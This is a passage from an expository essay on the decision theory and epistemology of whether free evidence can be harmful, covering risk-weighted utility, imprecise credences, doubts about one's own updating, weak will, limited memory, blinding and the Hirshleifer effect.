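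Another response is to give up externalism and say that the person learns only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. They would have learned this in all three situations, so their credence stays at 0.99 and looking does not make it less accurate. Das objects that people can misidentify even their own sensations, as when someone who expects scalding water puts a hand under an ice-cold tap and briefly mistakes the cold for heat. Das also objects that if all evidence is about appearances, it is hard to say what entitles anyone to believe in an outside world.

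The remaining option is to change how the agent updates. Pettigrew describes Miriam Schoenfield's proposal that agents should conditionalize on the fact that they received their evidence. In the clock case, this would reveal the hand's exact position. Both value theorems hold under this rule, whatever the evidence. But philosophers disagree about whether an agent in these cases could follow it. Schwarz suggests that if this is the best way to update, then the fact of having received the evidence may be the agent's real evidence. Facts about which evidence the agent received always form a partition, so the problem cases would disappear. *Updating for Externalists* proposes a different rule for externalists, arguing that conditionalization would let them raise their credence in a claim as high as they liked, whether or not it was true.

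Pettigrew keeps conditionalization and accepts that the cases can happen. If someone cares only about whether the hand is at an odd or even number, they shouldn't look at the clock. This seems the most natural response for an agent that would respond to a glance as the example describes, because a better way of updating doesn't help an agent that can't carry it out.

### The dogmatism puzzle

Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about misleading evidence in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman discussed it in his book *Thought* (1973). If true evidence can mislead, it might seem that people should avoid evidence against anything they know. Suppose Ana knows that her car is in the car park. Any evidence that it isn't there supports a falsehood, so it is misleading. Ana can work this out, and she doesn't want misleading evidence. By this reasoning, she should refuse to listen to anyone who tells her that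 the car has gone. The same reasoning applies to everything else she knows.

Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If a reliable friend tells Ana that the car has gone, she may no longer know that it is there. If so, she can't dismiss the report as misleading. Roy Sorensen later made a related point about the conditional "if my friend says the car has gone, he is wrong". Ana can know this only while she is unaware that he has said so, which means she can never use it to dismiss his report.

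This explains why Ana can't ignore a report she has already heard, but not why she should listen in the first place, when hearing the report might make her lose a piece of knowledge. The value theorem explains that better because it applies to the decision to listen.

Suppose Ana's credence that the car is there is 0.98, which many philosophers would consider enough for knowledge. Her friend has just walked past the spot. The chance that he will say the car has gone is 1% if it is there and 95% if it has gone. Hearing him say so would lower her credence that it is there to 0.34, so about a third of such reports would be misleading. Even so, she should expect listening to cut her inaccuracy from 0.0196 to about 0.0075. The argument for covering her ears leaves out this expected gain because it is based only on the case in which she is right.

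Some philosophers think that knowledge requires a credence of 1. If so, conditionalizing on the friend's report would never change Ana's mind, so the report would be useless but harmless. She would have a reason to avoid it only if she were certain and expected it to lower her confidence anyway. She would then expect the report to make her belief less accurate, but she would also expect not to conditionalize, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

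This leaves a danger for overconfident agents. An agent that avoids evidence against whatever it thinks it knows will also avoid the evidence that would correct it when it is wrongly certain, and its reasoning will seem sound to it. The best protection is to be certain of very little. Ana would have a better reason to walk away if she thought her friend was a gifted liar who would sway her more than he should.

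Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that an agent should keep beliefs that its earlier evidence supported even if its later evidence no longer supports them, partly because dropping them would foreseeably make its beliefs less accurate. An agent can do this without turning away new evidence.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Many truths make a person's beliefs more accurate without improving any of their choices. Someone who counted the blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn would have much more accurate beliefs about the lawn. Pettigrew uses this example to argue for giving some claims more weight than others when scoring accuracy. A slight improvement in someone's beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality might then add more to their score than knowing the exact number of blades. Neither has to affect what they do, so the weights reflect what they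 want to understand rather than what is useful to them.

In other cases, useful ignorance leaves the agent's beliefs less accurate. News of the ship would make the merchant's beliefs about it perfectly accurate, but the merchant is better off staying uncertain until the insurance is in place. Similarly, a glance at the clock makes the agent much more accurate about where the hand is, reducing the sum of its squared errors over the 60 positions from 0.98 to 0.67, but it also guarantees that the agent will lose the bet on odd or even.

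Conversely, Pettigrew shows that evidence can be worth having even if it is false in every possible situation. Suppose two trains leave from platform 1 and two from platform 2, and a faulty board always shows a passenger the wrong train from the right platform. A passenger who trusts the board will always go to the right platform, despite being wrong about the train.

An agent that cares about both accuracy and results needs an exchange rate between them. Pettigrew suggests asking how much utility the agent would give up for a given improvement in its score. For the patient who would find a positive result distressing, the 80% test lowers expected utility by 1.6 units but also reduces expected inaccuracy by about 0.067. The test is worth taking if the patient would give up more than about 2.4 units of utility for each 0.1 reduction in inaccuracy.

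## Do risk aversion and imprecise beliefs justify refusing evidence?

Some philosophers think a rational agent needn't have the exact credences or the neutral attitude to risk that Good's theorem assumes. An agent who lacks either can expect free evidence to make things worse.

### Extra weight for bad outcomes

The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that many people find sensible but expected utility theory forbids. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give a version in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

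| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A is safe, but prefer D to C, where neither option is safe. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. So according to expected utility theory, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D, however they value money.

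The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits these preferences. List an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. The usual example of a risk-averse agent has r(x) = x². Even if every dollar is worth the same to this agent, it values a coin toss for $10 at only 0.25 × 10 = $2.50. It prefers A (valued at 1,000) to B (990.1), but D (20) to C (12.1), which is the pattern Allais described.

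### Paying not to know

Kinney and Bright (2021), in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, apply the theory to a case of free information. John, who is white, can buy a train ticket for $50 or borrow his roommate's pass. If a conductor looks closely at the pass, John will be fined $250. He has a credence of 0.2 that the checks are biased in favour of white passengers. The chance of a close look is 0.1 if the checks are biased and 0.5 if they aren't. John can find out for free whether they are biased.

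If he doesn't find out whether there is bias, his credence that someone will look closely is 0.42, so he buys a ticket. He also buys one if he learns there is no bias. If he learns there is bias, borrowing the pass has an expected cost of only $25, so he borrows it. An agent that maximises expected utility would value finding out first at 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−25) = −45, $5 better than buying a ticket without finding out.

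Now suppose John is risk-averse, with r(x) = x². Finding out gives him a 2% chance of the fine, an 80% chance of paying for a ticket and an 18% chance of a free ride. Its risk-weighted value is

−250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50 = −56.30.

Buying a ticket without finding out is worth −50, so John would pay up to $6.30 to stay ignorant. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that an outcome's weight on this theory depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something better. The 2% chance of the fine gets a weight of about 4%, while the 18% chance of a free ride gets only about 3%.

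If John pays the fine, a true fact has misled him. The checks really are biased in his favour, but this conductor looked closely anyway. Buchak (2010) argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that the risk of misleading evidence can outweigh the gains from evidence that doesn't mislead. On the standard theory, the gains always at least make up for the risk.

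What John wants now also conflicts with what he will want later. Once he knows about the bias, borrowing the pass has a risk-weighted value of −47.5, so he will prefer it to buying a ticket. Before he knows, he would rather not follow a plan that leads him to borrow it. Staying ignorant keeps him from later making a choice he now rejects.

This kind of conflict arises on any theory that permits the Allais preferences. Suppose an agent who prefers A to B can first find out whether its ticket is one of the first 11. If the ticket isn't, A and B pay the same. If it is, B offers a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which the agent with r(x) = x² values at about 1,653, so the agent will switch to B. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing B, which the agent currently likes less than A. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, credits the general argument to Peter Wakker, who published it in 1988.

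### Does the refusal at least cost accuracy?

A defender of risk aversion could say that John's refusal serves his goals but is still an epistemic mistake. Buchak distinguishes practical from epistemic rationality and argues that their goals sometimes conflict. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that if it is rational to avoid risks in pursuing money, it should also be rational to avoid them in pursuing accuracy. An agent might then refuse evidence even if it cares only about accuracy.

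In Campbell-Moore and Salow's example, an agent has a credence of 0.65 in some claim, and free evidence will move it to either 0.7 or 0.6, with equal probability. The Brier score is unsuitable here because a risk-averse agent with r(x) = x² would expect a credence of 0.5 to score better than its own 0.65. They therefore divide the squared error by the credence or by one minus the credence, whichever is larger. On this measure, the agent rates its own credence above any other specific one. It should not look at the evidence, because its risk-weighted inaccuracy is 0.455 if it keeps its credence of 0.65 and 0.470 if it looks.

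Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that such cases exist for every smooth risk-averse r. The evidence in these cases is typically weak and would move the agent's credence only slightly. The argument depends on fitting the measure of accuracy to the agent's attitude to risk, so two agents with different attitudes may disagree about which of two beliefs is more accurate. This is awkward for a theory that is appealing partly because it separates attitudes to risk from what the agent values. Campbell-Moore and Salow don't decide whether to reject this kind of risk aversion or accept that avoiding evidence can be epistemically fine.

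### Imprecise credences and dilation

An agent has an imprecise credence if a range of probabilities represents its uncertainty better than a single number does. For example, if it has no idea how likely some claim P is, its credence in P might be the whole range from 0 to 1. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) use an urn example to show how imprecise credences can make free evidence unwelcome, and an example with a coin gives the same result.

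Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails, so its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. P is a proposition that has nothing to do with the coin. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether P is true offers to tell the agent whether "heads" and "P" match, meaning that they are both true or both false.

If they match, the coin landed heads if and only if P is true, so the agent's credence in heads must now equal its credence in P, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the coin landed heads if and only if P is false, and the credence in heads again covers the whole range. Either answer therefore spreads a credence that was exactly one half across the whole range, an effect statisticians call dilation.

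The bet's expected utility now ranges from −1 to 3. A maximin agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, so it turns down the bet and gets 0. It can foresee this before it hears the answer, so it would sacrifice up to 1 unit of utility to avoid hearing it.

Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee whose members each have an exact credence. A member who is certain of P wants to hear the answer and bet only if there is a match, a plan worth 1.5, while a member who is certain that P is false wants to hear it and bet only if there isn't one. Whatever the answer, one of these two will think the bet is sure to lose, and maximin lets that member veto it. All the members know this, so they agree beforehand not to ask.

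### Hearing the answer and ignoring it

The agent could also hear the answer and take the bet regardless. That policy is worth 1 however likely P is, while every other policy is worth less than 1 for some probability of P. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, prove a similar result for a wide class of decisions. In their example, a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. No way of using the address guarantees a lower expected loss than choosing the best treatment for patients in general.

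Trying to use the patient's address can make the diagnosis less accurate. If a third of such patients have tuberculosis and the rest have flu, a doctor who always diagnoses flu is wrong a third of the time. But if the doctor's credence in tuberculosis covers the whole range from 0 to 1 after learning the address, and the doctor then guards against the worst case, the best strategy is to pick a diagnosis at random, which is wrong half the time.

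The proof requires that the doctor know nothing about how address and disease are related, assign no probabilities to the possible relationships, and face losses that depend only on the disease. If the doctor knows something about the relationship, ignoring the address may no longer be best.

Giving the doctor exact probabilities doesn't always help. Suppose 45% of patients have tuberculosis, and the doctor adopts a uniform prior over how the disease might be related to living north or south of the river. The only previous patient lived in the north and had tuberculosis. By Grünwald and Halpern's formula, the doctor's credence that the next northern patient has it rises to 0.52, so the doctor switches diagnosis. If the river makes no difference, this raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%. Good's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it compares options by the agent's own credences.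 A doctor may choose a uniform prior because it is easy to compute with. The danger shrinks as the doctor sees more patients.

### Permitting ignorance without requiring it

Bradley and Steele think imprecise credences can be rational, but they find it hard to see how paying to avoid free evidence could be worthwhile, since a sensible person would just ignore unhelpful evidence. They therefore reject maximin in favour of a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility on every credence in the agent's range.

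Once the agent knows whether "heads" and "P" match, this rule permits it either to bet or not to bet, and it doesn't know beforehand which it will do. A committee member who is certain of P thinks that hearing the answer could be worth anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, depending on the agent's later choices. Refusing to hear it is worth 1, which falls inside that range, so the rule permits the agent to listen or to refuse.

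Bradley and Steele prove that the rule always permits an agent to take free evidence. Good's theorem implies that each committee member would do at least as well with the evidence as without it if that member made the later choices, and the rule permits all those choices. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better by never letting agents pay to stay ignorant.

This is a modest improvement. An agent that follows the rule can hear the answer and then turn down a bet it valued at 1 a moment earlier. The rule also doesn't determine whether an agent should listen.

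### Do these cases count against the theories?

Ye reports that Wakker and the philosopher Rachael Briggs treat the refusal of free evidence as a serious drawback of the theories that allow it. Briggs and Pettigrew have both argued that only agents who maximise expected utility are rational, but Buchak rejects their arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Buchak also applies the result to faith. *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012) describes faith in a claim as ending the search for evidence and acting as if the claim were true, and argues that this can be rational.

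Anyone who thinks the Allais preferences are reasonable can't easily treat every refusal of evidence as a mistake, because the refusals follow from those preferences if the agent will act on whatever it prefers later. Ye denies that the agent has to act on its later preferences. On Ye's account, more evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before the evidence arrived. John could find out about the bias and buy a ticket anyway, which would leave him as well off as if he had never asked.

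In both John's case and the coin case, the information seems to be harmful only because it leads to a later choice that the agent would reject beforehand. An agent that can keep to its plan has no reason to refuse the information, but one that can't may be right to refuse it, even if a better theory would have given the agent different preferences.

### Privilege as a test case

Kinney and Bright developed the train example to explain why members of privileged groups often don't know how privileged they are. John's reason for avoiding the truth depends on his race. For a Black passenger, borrowing a pass might be a bad gamble whether or not the checks are biased, so that passenger could safely learn whether they are. Self-interest and a dislike of risk are enough to explain John's choice, without any hostility towards others. Kinney and Bright conclude that campaigns to inform the powerful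 may achieve little, and they favour reducing inequality directly.

Kinney and Bright present this only as a possible explanation. It would apply only if privileged people overestimated their own risk of getting into trouble. There is some evidence that people who haven't broken the law overestimate the chance of punishment, but Kinney and Bright know of no study that tests whether privileged people overestimate it more.

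*Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance* (Yong 2024) argues that the result is fragile because it depends on how likely the agent is to face the choice. Yong keeps the numbers but changes the story. John sees one passenger shouting racial slurs at another. Leaving has a utility of −50. Intervening has a utility of 0 if it works and −250 if the abuser turns on him. The abuser is less likely to turn on him if the abuser is biased towards white people. If John is certain to face this choice, he avoids learning about the bias, as before. But if he thinks there is only a 50% chance that he will face it, learning is worth about −36.6 and not learning −37.5, so he would rather know. He avoids the information only if that chance is above about 61%.

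The reversal happens because John now faces a gamble even if he stays ignorant. Knowing about the bias raises his chance of ending up with 0 from 0.5 to 0.59, which raises the weight of that outcome from 0.25 to 0.35. If he is certain to face the choice, knowing raises that chance from 0 to 0.18, but the weight rises only from 0 to 0.03.

Yong also varies John's starting credence in the bias and suggests that a higher credence gives him some immunity. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 does move the threshold from 61% to about 73%. But if he is certain to face the choice, he would give up more to stay ignorant at the higher credence, about 9.4 units instead of 6.3.

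John's attitude to risk matters more. With r(x) = x^1.1, he is only slightly risk-averse and wants to know. With r(x) = x³, he would value intervening at −67.75 even if he knew about the bias, so he would leave anyway and the knowledge would do him no harm. Yong's conclusion that more risk-averse agents avoid the information in at least as many cases is therefore true only up to a certain level of risk aversion. If r(x) = x^k and John is certain to face the choice, he avoids the information only when k is between about 1.3 and 2.1.

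The result also depends on John using the information only once. Suppose he expects to make 100 train journeys and evaluates them together. If he learned that the checks were biased, borrowing the pass each time would save him about $2,500 on average, with less than a one in a thousand chance of costing more than tickets. He should therefore find out whether the checks are biased, even with r(x) = x². So Kinney and Bright's model fits someone about to take one particular gamble much better than it fits lifelong ignorance of a fact with many uses. Because relevance matters, Yong suggests teaching people about privilege early, before they have a risky use for the knowledge in mind.

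## When should an agent distrust what it will do with a fact?

John avoided learning about the ticket checks because the news would have led him to take a gamble he rejected beforehand. An agent with exact credences and a neutral attitude to risk can face the same problem if it might misread the evidence or lack the will to act on it.

Take the patient with the 80% test. The test raises expected utility from 70 to 83.6 if the patient uses it properly. But suppose the patient might act on it the wrong way round, refusing treatment after a positive result and accepting it after a negative one. That would be worth only 14 + 38.4 = 52.4. If the chance of this mistake is q, looking is worth

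83.6(1 − q) + 52.4q = 83.6 − 31.2q,

which falls below 70 once q exceeds about 0.44. A patient that unreliable should refuse the test.

This condition is demanding, since even a patient who tossed a coin to decide how to read the result would have a q of only 0.5. When the evidence is weaker, a smaller q is enough to justify refusing the test. A 60% test would gain the patient 3.2 if used properly and lose 7.2 if reversed, so the patient should refuse it once q exceeds about 0.31. In general, if using a fact properly would gain G and misusing it would lose L, compared with not knowing it, the agent should decline to learn it when the chance of misuse is more than G/(G + L).

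### Neth's argument

Neth argues that a rational agent shouldn't be as sure that it will conditionalize as Good's theorem requires. Whether it will conditionalize is a fact about its future behaviour, and a stroke, a drug or a common fallacy could prevent it. Neth adds that AI agents can malfunction too. An agent that gave no credence to such failures could never come to suspect one, because conditionalizing can't raise a credence of zero. The agent can still plan to conditionalize, as a runner can plan to finish a race while admitting that she might not.

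In Neth's main example, Ann can bet on the second of two coin tosses. She thinks the coin may be biased but has no idea which way, so seeing the first toss land heads should raise her credence in heads on the second from a half to two thirds. She can decline to bet, make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or make a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she doesn't see the first toss, she can't expect to make money. If she sees it and updates correctly, she will make the modest bet that the second toss will match the first, with an expected gain of a third of a dollar.

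However, Ann might overreact to a single toss and become over 90% confident that the second will match it. (Neth's figure is exactly 90%, but at that point the two bets are tied.) She would then prefer the reckless bet, which by her present credences loses $2 on average. With G = 1/3 and L = 2, she should look away if she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven. This threshold is much lower than the patient's because overreacting would lead Ann to choose an option far worse than any she would otherwise choose.

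If Ann knew that the coin was fair, seeing the first toss would not help her predict the second and could only do harm. Any chance that she would fall for the gambler's fallacy and bet against a repeat of the first result could then be a reason not to look.

Neth's conclusion holds even if Ann always conditionalizes perfectly. If all her friends have committed the fallacy and she has no reason to think she is different, she should take seriously the risk that she will too.

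Neth also proves two general results, assuming that the agent's errors are unrelated to which option is best. (This excludes lucky errors, such as hunches that happen to be right.) Doubts about updating never make information more valuable, and any such doubt, however small, makes free information harmful in some possible decision. The second result is less alarming than it sounds, because Neth proves it by constructing a bet that the agent would accept only if it made the mistake in question. An agent that rarely errs may seldom face such a decision.

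Overreaction could explain why people sometimes refuse information in everyday life. If a marker in someone's blood has risen but is still in the normal range, they may see a worrying trend in random variation and ask for needless tests. An investor who checks a portfolio every day may trade on small fluctuations. People also have reason to avoid a skilled manipulator who tells them only true things. Neth considers overreaction a plausible explanation but has no conclusive argument for it, since people may simply dislike bad news.

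### Weak will

An agent can update its beliefs perfectly and still expect to misuse a fact, because its preferences will have changed by the time it acts. Many people give extra weight to the present, so they plan to start work tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes they would rather start the day after.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model someone with this weakness who is deciding how much to consume of something that may harm them later. They can find out for free how harmful it is, but they can't commit their future selves to a choice. Someone who fears a habit is very harmful may abstain. If they learned it was only moderately harmful, they might give in, even though they now think moderate harm is reason enough to abstain.

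In the model, such a person may stop learning before they know the answer. Carrillo and Mariotti call this strategic ignorance, and they prove that every equilibrium with this feature is better for all of the person's successive selves than the one in which they learn everything. (An equilibrium here is a pattern of choices in which each self does the best it can, given what the later selves will do.)

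Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, apply the idea to people's knowledge of their own abilities. Suppose a project requires 30 units of effort from a student and, if it succeeds, later gives her a benefit worth 100 of the same units. When it is time to work, she will count the later benefit at half its value, so she will work only if she thinks her chance of success is above 0.6. But when she plans ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she discounts them equally and thinks the project is worth doing if the chance is above 0.3.

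She thinks her chance of success is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and a free aptitude test would tell her which. Without the test, she will go by the average of 0.7 and do the work, for an expected gain of 70 − 30 = 40. If she takes the test, she will work only if her chance is 0.9, so her expected gain is 0.5 × 60 = 30. The test does harm because she won't do the work if her chance is 0.5, even though it would still be worth doing.

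Not knowing wouldn't always help her. Suppose instead that her chance is 0.9 with probability three-quarters and 0.1 with probability one-quarter. The average is still 0.7, so without the test she would still work, for an expected gain of 40. With the test, her expected gain is 0.75 × 60 = 45, because she would give up the project if her chance were only 0.1. Whether she should take the test therefore depends on whether bad news would put her off work that is still worth doing.

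Good news can also reduce motivation. If the student only needs to pass an exam, learning that she is very able may tempt her to study less. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why some people play down their past successes.

Someone who has already heard bad news about themselves might try to forget it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can influence what they remember, but they know that their memories are selective. A student who always suppresses bad news can therefore never be sure that she received only good news, even when she did. Charles Darwin, by contrast, immediately wrote down any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

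Ignorance can also make it easier to give in to temptation. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (2016), 58% of participants chose to ignore free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more. So an agent that wants to avoid learning a fact should ask whether that wish comes from its long-term plan or from the impulse the plan was supposed to control.

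### Limited memory

In standard models of the value of information, an agent can store and process whatever it receives. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, ask why natural selection might favour animals that ignore easily obtained and potentially useful data. One answer is the burden of storing and processing the data. Another is that the animal has automatic mental processes that it can't switch off and that lead it to act badly.

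*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) shows how limited memory can make it best to ignore some possibilities altogether. In the model, an agent receives an endless series of noisy signals about the state of the world and repeatedly guesses the state. The agent's memory has a fixed number of settings, and after each signal the memory can only stay at its current setting or move to another.

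Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities, A, B and C, and the memory has three settings. Each signal points to one possibility, and it is twice as likely to point to the true one as to each of the others. If the agent used one setting for each possibility and always guessed the one the latest signal pointed to, it would be right 50% of the time.

Alternatively, the agent could ignore signals for C, never guess it, and use the spare setting for being unsure between A and B. It would then need two signals for B, with none for A in between, to go from confident of A to confident of B. If it is also slow to leave its confident settings, it will be right almost 80% of the time when the truth is A or B. It will always be wrong when the truth is C, but its overall accuracy is still about 53%. By Leung's formulas, ignoring C is better than the first method whenever a signal is less than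 three times as likely to point to the truth as to each alternative. With clearer signals, the agent does better by considering all three.

More generally, how much an agent should ignore depends on the number of possibilities relative to the size of its memory. An agent with enough memory should ignore nothing. When memory is scarce, it is best to ignore possibilities that are unlikely, unimportant or hard to tell apart from others. Ignoring possibilities can lead to lasting disagreement. For example, two teammates may each ignore the possibility that their own ability is low. If the team keeps doing badly, each will blame the other, and they may never agree even if they see the same results forever.

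Leung's result is consistent with Good's theorem because the information isn't free. Attending to C uses memory that the agent needs for A and B. The agent also hears the signals for C but ignores them, which it can do because it fixed its rule for using memory in advance. An agent that couldn't help attending to the signals would have a reason to avoid hearing them.

### True information that distracts

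Attention is limited too, and a true fact can draw it away from a more important one. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether accurate causal information helps people make everyday choices. In one question, a new student wants to avoid gaining weight while having time for friends and homework. Participants could advise her to take a half-hour walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less TV. The researchers counted diet as correct because it affects weight most directly.

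Some participants saw only the question, while others also saw a short text or a simple diagram, based on current health guidance, showing what affects body weight. Another question asked how a man with type 2 diabetes should handle an evening out at a fast food restaurant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original experiments and in a repetition with new participants. The diabetes rows cover only people who didn't have type 2 diabetes.

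| Question | Participants | No information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1,718 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Weight, repeated | 567 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 77.4 |
| Diabetes | 559 | 69.9 | – | 86.6 |
| Diabetes, repeated | 320 | 66.9 | – | 86.6 |

The information made people worse at the familiar problem and better at the unfamiliar one. Their confidence followed the same pattern. In the repetition, the diagram lowered the share who were "very confident" from 82.6% to 69.5% for weight and raised it from 41.7% to 68.8% for diabetes. The text and the diagram about weight both raised the share who chose the weekend walk, from 9.1% to 14.5%. Exercise does affect weight, so these participants may have used a true fact to reach a worse answer.

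A final experiment with 586 people included a question about reducing the risk in a retirement portfolio. Causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not people had managed a retirement plan. The same participants got about 80% of made-up problems right, such as how to make a conveyor belt go faster, so they could understand causal information. People with type 2 diabetes also seemed to do worse on diabetes questions with the extra information, but each experiment included only about 20 of them.

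Zheng and colleagues suspected that people struggle to combine new information with what they already believe. *Less is more*, a follow-up by Kleinberg and Marsh, suggests that people struggle more with knowing which parts of the information to use. Kleinberg and Marsh asked 300 people questions on 12 everyday topics with no diagram, a full diagram of the relevant causes, or a simple one that showed only what the question required. Averaged over the topics, people were right 57% of the time with no diagram, 59% with the full one and 68% with the simple one. On some topics, the full diagram made people less accurate than no diagram did, with accuracy falling from 44% to 28% for choosing a college.

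In another of their experiments, adding just two factors to the simple diagrams lowered accuracy from about 75% to 63%. But when the researchers kept the full diagram and highlighted the relevant part, accuracy was about 81%, compared with 65% without the highlighting. The two groups had the same facts, so the facts themselves can't have been the problem. (Irrelevant text can distract language models too.)

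Participants in these studies gave advice about imaginary people, and the researchers decided which answers were correct. The results show that true information can make decisions worse on average, but someone deciding whether to look at a diagram would also need to know whether it is likely to mislead them in particular.

### Bias and blinding

Sometimes people can predict which way a fact will push their judgement. A teacher who knows that George got an A on his first paper has some evidence about the quality of his second, but may give it too much weight. Neth uses this case to explain why blind grading can be sensible even though it withholds relevant information.

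Drug trials often use blinding for the same reason. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked at 21 trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others didn't. When the outcome was a matter of judgement, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds of a good outcome by an average of 36%. But in 2020, Helene Moustgaard and colleagues compared more than 1,000 trials and found no average difference in results between blinded and unblinded ones. The 2012 comparison is more direct because both groups of assessors judged the same patients, while separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding.

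Orchestras began putting candidates behind a screen so that the jury could hear but not see them. In a 2000 study of audition records from American orchestras, Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse concluded that screens helped women advance and win places. However, some of their estimates were imprecise, and one pointed consistently in the other direction.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran a controlled experiment on peer review at a 2017 computer science conference, in which two reviewers of each paper knew who had written it and two did not. Knowing the names raised the odds that a reviewer would recommend a famous author's paper by about 60%. This shows that the names affected the reviewers, but not that they made the reviews less accurate. Famous authors may write better papers, in which case a reviewer who gave the names their proper weight would have judged more accurately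 by knowing them.

Forensic examiners can check their judgements against earlier ones. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had judged to match years before. The experts were told that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity, and four of them changed their verdicts. This suggests that true background about a case could also sway an examiner who should be looking only at the prints. The study isn't itself an example of harmful information, because the story was false, and five people is a very small sample.

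Blinding is easiest to justify when the fact has little to do with the question, since G is then close to zero and even a small risk of bias outweighs it. Blinding usually requires a second person who knows the fact and can withhold it. An examiner working alone can't remove the misleading details from a case file without reading them.

### Why not repair the reasoning instead?

An agent that would misuse a fact should often correct the fault and then learn the fact. Suppose the patient has a 0.5 chance of acting on the 80% test the wrong way round. Taking the test is then worth 68, and refusing it is worth 70, so the patient should refuse. If the patient could reduce that chance to 0.2, taking the test would be worth about 77.4. The patient should therefore correct the fault first if doing so reduces utility by less than about 7.4 units.

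However, a repair takes time, and the patient may have to decide about the test today. Refusing today's test doesn't stop the patient from learning to interpret the next one. A repair may also fail without the agent noticing. Even judges, who are trained to set evidence aside, couldn't always do so.

Some of these agents also make no reasoning errors. The student with the aptitude test updates correctly and predicts her own behaviour accurately, so better reasoning would only make her more certain that bad news would stop her working. Leung's agent ignores C because that is the best use of its memory, and it would need a larger memory to do better.

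The easiest fix may be to change how the agent receives the fact. Highlighting the relevant part of a diagram improved people's decisions more than withholding the diagram did, and it didn't require them to reason better. An agent that expects to be distracted could ask for a summary of what is relevant to its decision before it considers refusing the information altogether.

The objection is strongest against an agent that habitually refuses information. People learn to weigh evidence partly by using it and seeing how things turn out, so someone who refuses every test gets no practice. Such an agent could accept information when little is at stake and record how well it uses what it learns. It would then have some evidence about q, which it would otherwise have to guess.

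## When does knowing hurt because of how others respond?

An agent that updates correctly and keeps to its plans can still lose by learning a fact, because other people may treat the agent differently once they learn the fact too, or learn that the agent knows it. The merchant who couldn't insure a ship after news of the storm lost out this way.

### Public news and lost insurance

Suppose Alice and Bob each have 100 and an independent 50% chance of losing all of it. Each person's utility is the square root of their wealth, so 100 gives a utility of 10 and 50 gives about 7.07. They maximise expected utility and dislike risk only because extra money matters less to them the more they have. On their own, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

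They could instead agree to pool whatever is left and split it equally. There is a 25% chance that both keep their money, a 50% chance that only one does, and a 25% chance that neither does. Each person's expected utility is 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07, or about 6.04. Each values the agreement as much as a certain 36.4, compared with a certain 25 for facing the risk alone.

Now suppose someone announces both outcomes before they agree to pool. If both have kept their money or both have lost it, pooling changes nothing. If only one has lost, the other refuses to share. Before the announcement, each therefore expects 5 again, and both would pay to stop it.

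*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a market in which people own claims to corn that pay out only in certain states of the world, such as good or bad weather. If everyone learns the true state before trading opens, no one will buy the claims that turn out to be worthless. A community of risk-averse people would therefore pay an outsider who knew the state to keep quiet until they had traded. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

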